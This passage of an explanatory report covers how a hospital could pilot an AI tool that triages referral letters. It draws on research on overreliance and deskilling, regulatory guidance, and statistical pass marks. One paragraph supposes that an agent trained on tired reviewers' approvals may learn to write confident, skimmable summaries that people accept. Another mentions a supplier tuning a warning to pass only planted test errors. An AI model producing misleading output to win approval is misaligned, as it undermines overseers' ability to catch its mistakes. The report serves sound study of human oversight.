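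The average can also improve while some people get worse. At Penda, most clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved as the weeks passed, but the 10% who ignored the most alerts began to ignore more again towards the end.

Work can change in ways that accuracy measures miss. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a workplace study in which people with generative AI took on more kinds of tasks, worked on several at once and found their work more intense and fragmented. They argue for following users over long periods at many sites, since separate local pilots rarely record the same things and are hard to compare. They have an interest in this conclusion because they are building a service to do such follow-up. Still, hospitals testing the same tool would learn more if they agreed on a few common measures beforehand.

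### Whether unaided skill fades

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for skill loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on, whether the doctor used it depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

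| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). It stayed lower after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

Critics object that the study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. The patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's signal and searched less carefully on days without it. Less careful searching would harm patients just as much as a real loss of skill, but doctors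 could probably correct it sooner.

The last two rows of the table show why an early baseline matters. A trial that began when the AI arrived would have shown a gain of 3 points, even though detection with AI was lower than before anyone used AI. Skill loss could explain this pattern, but so could a change in patients or workload. To distinguish between these causes, researchers would have to introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres and measure unaided detection at all centres before and after its introduction.

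### The argument that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this problem is worse for AI agents. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when she has to step in. To supervise an agent, a person has to know the work, follow a long series of steps and stay sceptical, but using the agent gives her less practice at all three. She also gets so many requests for approval that she stops reading them. If developers then train the next version on her approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

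Each step is plausible, but the evidence for lasting damage is thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity during assisted writing is to be expected if the model does part of the work, and it doesn't show that people write worse afterwards. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments in their 2026 analysis don't establish effects on learning or keeping a skill.

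Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but they don't show that skills decline.

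The Penda trial, by Korom and colleagues, provides some evidence against the general decline that Mitchell and colleagues would predict. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. Clinicians with the tool were apparently making fewer mistakes before it warned them, but they may only have learned which notes avoid a red response. Nobody took the tool away to see whether the improvement would last.

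The difference may lie in what people still do themselves. AI Consult responds after the clinician has written something, so she practises the whole task and gets feedback on it. The colonoscopy system helps while the doctor is still searching. An agent that does the entire job leaves its user the least practice, so the worry about losing skills seems most justified there. The developers' refusal to work without AI is weak evidence of lost skill, because people can dislike working without a tool and still know how to do so.

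Mitchell and colleagues also suggest signs that a pilot team can track even if it doesn't accept their argument: review time falls while approvals stay constant, users override the agent less often, and users stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign could also mean that the user has become more skilled or the agent more accurate. Planted errors help to distinguish these explanations, because a user who reviews faster and still catches the errors has probably become more skilled. As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI.

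The hospital could test this remedy by having a random half of the nurses sort letters without the tool one day a month, then giving all the nurses the same unaided test after six months.

### How long to run a pilot

None of these trials establishes a minimum length for a pilot, but they show that a month can be too short. Penda needed more than a month to get measurable results on diagnosis and treatment, and the Volvo drivers' attention changed within four weeks. For the referral tool, the hospital could reasonably allow a month for settling in, analyse that month separately, and then measure for at least two more months. If nurses' reading times or catch rates are still changing at the end, the hospital should keep measuring. It should then repeat a few measurements after six and twelve months, because three months is too short to rule out a slow loss of skill.

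The hospital has to test unaided skill before the nurses first use the tool, since it can't recover that baseline later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d in a share p, each round of testing needs roughly

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

letters. If the hospital wants to notice a fall from 82.5% to 77.5%, it needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 1,024 letters, or about 51 for each of the 20 nurses. That is a day's work per nurse. The formula treats the decisions as independent, so the real number may be somewhat higher. The two rounds need different letters of similar difficulty, with half of the nurses starting on each set. Clinics still waiting for the tool should take the same tests, or the hospital will face the same objections as the Polish study.

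A new model can arrive before the pilot ends. AP (2026) reports an analysis that found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The analysis is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Whatever the exact pace, a hospital can't repeat a three-month pilot for every update. Once it has run the new version on its fixed set of letters, it can choose what to repeat with the nurses:

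| What the update changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes, of the same kinds | A small sample of nurses' decisions |
| New kinds of mistakes | Nurses' predictions of the tool's mistakes, and planted errors of the new kinds |
| The screen, the wording or the number of alerts | Reading time, overrides, workload and ease of use |
| The tool now acts without waiting for a nurse | Everything, with a new comparison group |

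A new version of the tool that makes fewer mistakes still needs testing, because nurses can become complacent with it. If the supplier allows it, the hospital can give the new version to a randomly chosen half of the nurses for the first few weeks and compare them with colleagues who still use the old one. Nobody has to give up the tool, as some nurses would in a comparison with no tool at all.

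## What official guidance asks for and how to set pass marks

Before the pilot starts, the hospital should decide which results would stop it from putting the tool into general use. Official documents describe in detail how to test a system with users, but rarely specify how many errors are too many. They also differ in legal force. A law binds the companies it covers, guidance describes what an authority would like to see, and a draft may still change. Most are written for the company that makes the system, so a hospital buying the system can ask for the company's test results.

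### Medical devices in the United States

US regulations require makers of certain medical devices to check that the design works as intended. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends how to do this with users. The test should cover every critical task, meaning any task, however rare, that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The manufacturer should define success for each task beforehand. Participants should get the same training as real users, and then a break of at least an hour before the test, because people forget. The manufacturer's own employees should almost never take part.

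The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The number comes from Faulkner's experiment, in which groups of 15 found 97% of a program's problems on average and never less than 90%. The FDA treats 15 as a practical minimum for finding design flaws, and says the test isn't meant to measure how often an error occurs or to compare that rate with a numerical limit.

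The manufacturer has to find the cause of every error and near miss. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test. If the manufacturer had proposed a warning or more training instead, it would also have needed data showing that the change worked.

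This approach works well for a confusing screen, but less well for overreliance. A nurse who accepts a wrong mark may find nothing confusing. The hospital needs to know both why this happens and how often, and a test with fifteen nurses can give only a rough estimate of how often.

The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which has applied since 1 August, explains when a company should submit test results. If a new or changed device has critical tasks that need attention, the company considers how complex the interface is, how it has performed in use and how well existing safeguards work. It can then leave the results out if it explains why. Lenz (2026) warns in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that reviewers may ask for them anyway.

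One of the FDA's examples shows how a human factors review could miss a problem with an AI update. A company improves the algorithm that finds lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the screen unchanged, so the FDA asks for only a short summary of the human factors work. The FDA also reviews the algorithm's performance, and it would look more closely if user training or the device's labelling changed. But if the company doesn't tell users what has changed, they may keep watching for the old version's mistakes, and nothing in this example would reveal that.

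In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, marked as not for implementation, the FDA distinguishes the model's performance alone from that of the "human-device team". It asks whether users do at least as well with the device as without it. It says companies should set criteria for success and failure in advance, justify them clinically, justify the number of cases, and record which version of the model they tested. For more complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical study of how users interpreted the output and what they did next, which is close to measuring overreliance.

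Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risk of such devices and evaluate them before sale. It proposes to consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, an approach that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports in principle. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

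The FDA's 2025 draft also refers companies to DECIDE-AI (2022), a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision aids. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should report how far users agreed with the AI and when and why they departed from it, but the guideline does not set a pass mark for agreement.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and to disregard or override the output. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often users accept wrong output. A company might try to comply by adding an on-screen warning, but a warning is weak evidence that users will catch wrong output.

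Article 9 comes closer to requiring pass marks, because companies have to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify the figures, so companies choose their own, and they can set thresholds for the system alone, without any for how well people perform when using it.

Articles 60 and 61 cover tests in real conditions before a system goes on sale. They apply to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and emergency triage. The authorities must approve the company's test plan, and the test can last up to six months, extendable once by up to six more. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The referral tool would probably count as a medical device, so its maker would test it under the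 EU's separate rules for clinical studies of devices.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 9 and 14, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not propose postponing Articles 60 and 61. A hospital should ask its supplier which date applies to the product.

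### Defence, aviation and standards in progress

The US Department of Defense wants testers to help write the requirements for AI-enabled systems, because a requirement can be testable in principle but impossible to test with the time and equipment available. For example, "Operators shall have calibrated trust" can't be tested until somebody specifies a task and a measure. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says it is not a directive. It excludes decision aids that don't act physically, so it wouldn't cover a military version of the referral tool. It also says that the department's measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

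The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance includes objectives for explaining the system's outputs and for sharing work between people and the system. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, is developing a standard specifically for testing people and AI together, with the working title HAISTE (*Proposed Standard*, 2025). It would cover whether people notice and respond properly when the AI is wrong, and whether having AI changes their performance in unintended ways. HFES plans it as an industry guidance standard for developers, testers and certification bodies. When HFES announced the project in August 2025, a working group of 12 was still developing an outline.

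NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also called NIST AI 200-2, is a draft, and comments on it closed on 6 October. Under the framework, an organisation states its objectives, then chooses what to measure, runs the tests and interprets the results. The draft contains no standard list of tests to pass, a point Marks (2026) makes with approval in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* in September, and it is already available for use. In July 2025, NIST separately proposed a general standard on AI testing, which would also be a framework because NIST considers the methods to be changing too fast for detailed instructions.

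The documents differ most in what a tester has to produce:

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors guidance (2016) | Guidance | At least 15 people per user group and a cause for every error | Counts if it causes an error in a critical task |
| FDA guidance on submissions (2026) | Guidance, applied since August 2026 | Test results, or a justification for leaving them out | No separate measure |
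| FDA draft on AI devices (2025) | Draft | Success criteria and a justified sample size | Can be measured by studying how users act on the output |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Voluntary | Disclosure of methods and results | Researchers report users' agreement with the AI |
| EU AI Act | Law, with staged dates | Thresholds that the company sets in advance | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it |
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI (2025) | Guidance | Requirements that testers can actually test | Calibrated trust is among the things to test |
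| HFES standard, HAISTE | Proposed | Methods and measures, still to be written | Detection of AI errors is within its scope |
| NIST AI 200-2 (2026) | Draft | A process for choosing tests | The organisation decides |

None of this guidance sets a limit on the share of wrong marks that users may accept. This is reasonable, because a rate that is tolerable for travel tips would be reckless for chemotherapy, but it means the hospital has to set the limit itself.

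### Ranking errors by harm

The US Air Force has long set pass marks in advance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that each programme has a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points, and that a system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. The National Academies also conclude that this strict sequence doesn't work for AI, which needs testing throughout its life. The hospital can still write a similar plan, as long as it doesn't treat one pass as permanent.

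It should start with the errors that could hurt patients most:

| Error | Worst plausible result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting "routine" for an emergency, such as a stroke | Death or lasting disability | No general use until the team has found and fixed the cause of every case |
| Accepting "routine" for another urgent letter | Cancer treatment starts months late | Below 20% of these wrong marks |
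| Changing a right "urgent" to "routine" | The same delay | Below 2% of right "urgent" marks |
| Accepting "urgent" for a routine letter | A wasted early appointment | Below 50% of these wrong marks |

The first row follows the FDA's approach of investigating each error, because emergencies are too rare in a pilot to give a useful error rate. The other rows need numeric pass marks, and the hospital shouldn't let a good result in one row make up for a bad result in another.

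The 20% comes from what the hospital wants to achieve. Let m be the share of urgent letters that the tool wrongly marks "routine", a the share of those wrong marks that nurses accept, and b the share of right "urgent" marks that they change to "routine". The share of urgent patients who end up in the slow queue is then

m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose nurses without the tool leave 8% of urgent letters as "routine", and the hospital wants to halve that to 4%. If m is 10% and b is 2%, then a can be at most (0.04 − 0.9 × 0.02) / 0.1 = 22%, which the hospital rounds down to 20%. In the earlier pilot, nurses accepted 55% of all wrong marks. If they accepted wrong "routine" marks at the same rate, they would miss 7.3% of urgent letters, only slightly fewer than the 8% they miss without the tool.

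The calculation also shows when the pass mark has to change. If an update cuts m from 10% to 5%, nurses could accept up to 42% of the wrong marks and the hospital would still meet its aim. The hospital might prefer to keep the pass mark at 20% so that patients benefit from the update.

### How many accepted errors still pass

Suppose nurses accept 18% of the wrong "routine" marks in the pilot. That is below 20%, but their true rate could easily be higher. If the hospital looked only at the observed rate, nurses with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass about half the time. It should therefore require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to fall below the pass mark. For a pass mark L and n independent decisions, this happens with Wilson's method when the observed rate is below

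L − 1.96 × √(L(1 − L)/n)

The hospital can work out the permitted number of accepted errors before the pilot starts. The table uses a pass mark of 20% and assumes, as before, a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same nurse:

| Nurses | Wrong "routine" marks per nurse | Decisions | Worth as many independent decisions as | Most accepted errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
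| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 24 (12%) |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 | 26 (13%) |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 | 58 (14.5%) |

This rule protects patients, but some good tools will fail it. With 20 nurses and ten errors each, a tool passes about four times in five if nurses' true rate of accepting wrong marks is 10%. If the true rate is 15%, which also meets the hospital's standard, the tool passes only about once in five. With 40 nurses, the tool is almost certain to pass at a true rate of 10% and passes a little under half the time at 15%. A supplier that is confident in its tool therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger pilot.

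With 200 decisions from 20 nurses, the system passes if nurses accept 24 errors or fewer. If they accept 56 or more, the whole interval lies above 20% and the system clearly fails. Anything from 25 to 55 is inconclusive, and the hospital will be tempted to keep testing until the results improve. Each extra check of the results raises the chance of passing by luck. If the hospital might want a second round of the same size, it should plan for it at the start and use 2.18 instead of 1.96 to calculate the interval in both rounds. This lowers the first-round limit from 24 to 22.

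### What each result leads to

A failed pass mark doesn't show what to do next. The hospital should write down the options before anyone has seen results, while nobody yet has a favourite:

| What the pilot shows | Decision |
|---|---|
| Many accepted errors share a cause on the screen, such as an attachment that is hard to open | Redesign, then retest |
| Nurses can't predict which letters the tool gets wrong, and nurses who can predict this catch more errors | Retrain, then retest |
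| Nurses pass on typed letters but fail on letters with attachments | Use the tool for typed letters only |
| Nurses miss more urgent letters with the tool than the comparison group does without it | Refuse the tool |
| Nurses fail again after a redesign or retraining | Refuse the tool or narrow its use |

Retraining is the cheapest option, so it is the one a hospital is most likely to choose for the wrong reason. Nurses may know more afterwards without making better decisions, as happened with the drivers whom Zhang, Kim and Brennan trained. The hospital should follow the FDA's rule and count retraining as a remedy only once new results show that it worked.

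Narrower use also needs its own evidence. If the hospital wants to judge letters with attachments separately, each of its 20 nurses might see five wrong marks on such letters. To pass, nurses could accept the wrong mark in at most 10 of those 100 decisions. If the tool stops marking letters with attachments, nurses might take a missing mark to mean nothing is wrong. A label such as "not checked" would be safer than a blank, and the hospital should test the label too.

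Someone who isn't responsible for buying the tool should sign and date the plan before the first session. Doctors who receive the referrals should help set the pass marks, and so should patients, because a referral wrongly marked "routine" can harm them.

### Are pass marks arbitrary?

The 20% limit is calculated, but it still depends on somebody's decision that missing 4% of urgent letters would be acceptable. A critic could fairly ask why it isn't 18% or 25%. With this limit, 24 accepted errors lead to general use and 25 don't, although the difference between those results is unimportant.

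But the hospital can't avoid having a limit. If managers look at the results without one and approve the tool after nurses have accepted 35% of the wrong marks, they have decided that 35% is acceptable, and they have done so after paying for the pilot and perhaps announcing the tool. If they write the limit down before the pilot, other people can challenge it then, for example a cancer specialist who thinks 4% is far too high. The exact figure is partly arbitrary whenever it is chosen, so it is better to choose it before anyone knows whether the tool will pass.

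A more serious problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Marks reports that NIST's August draft applies it to AI evaluation. Nurses could meet the 20% limit by changing every "routine" mark to "urgent", which would fill the clinics with patients who could have waited. Using several pass marks makes this harder. A supplier could also add a warning that works only on the kinds of errors the hospital plants, which is harder if the hospital tests with new errors that the tool itself made. The hospital would also have to count how many correct "routine" marks nurses change. The table of pass marks leaves this out, and even a low rate could overwhelm the clinics.

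Marks also worries that managers will see a pass and assume that they have dealt with the risk. The hospital can guard against this by reporting the interval and the untested conditions with every verdict, such as "passed, 8% to 19%, not tested on letters in Polish".

Sometimes a pass mark will turn out to be wrong. For example, the pilot may show that specialists spot and correct most letters wrongly marked "routine" within a day, so each error does less harm than the hospital assumed. The hospital should then report the result against the original pass mark, explain the change in writing and apply the new pass mark to letters not yet used in the pilot.
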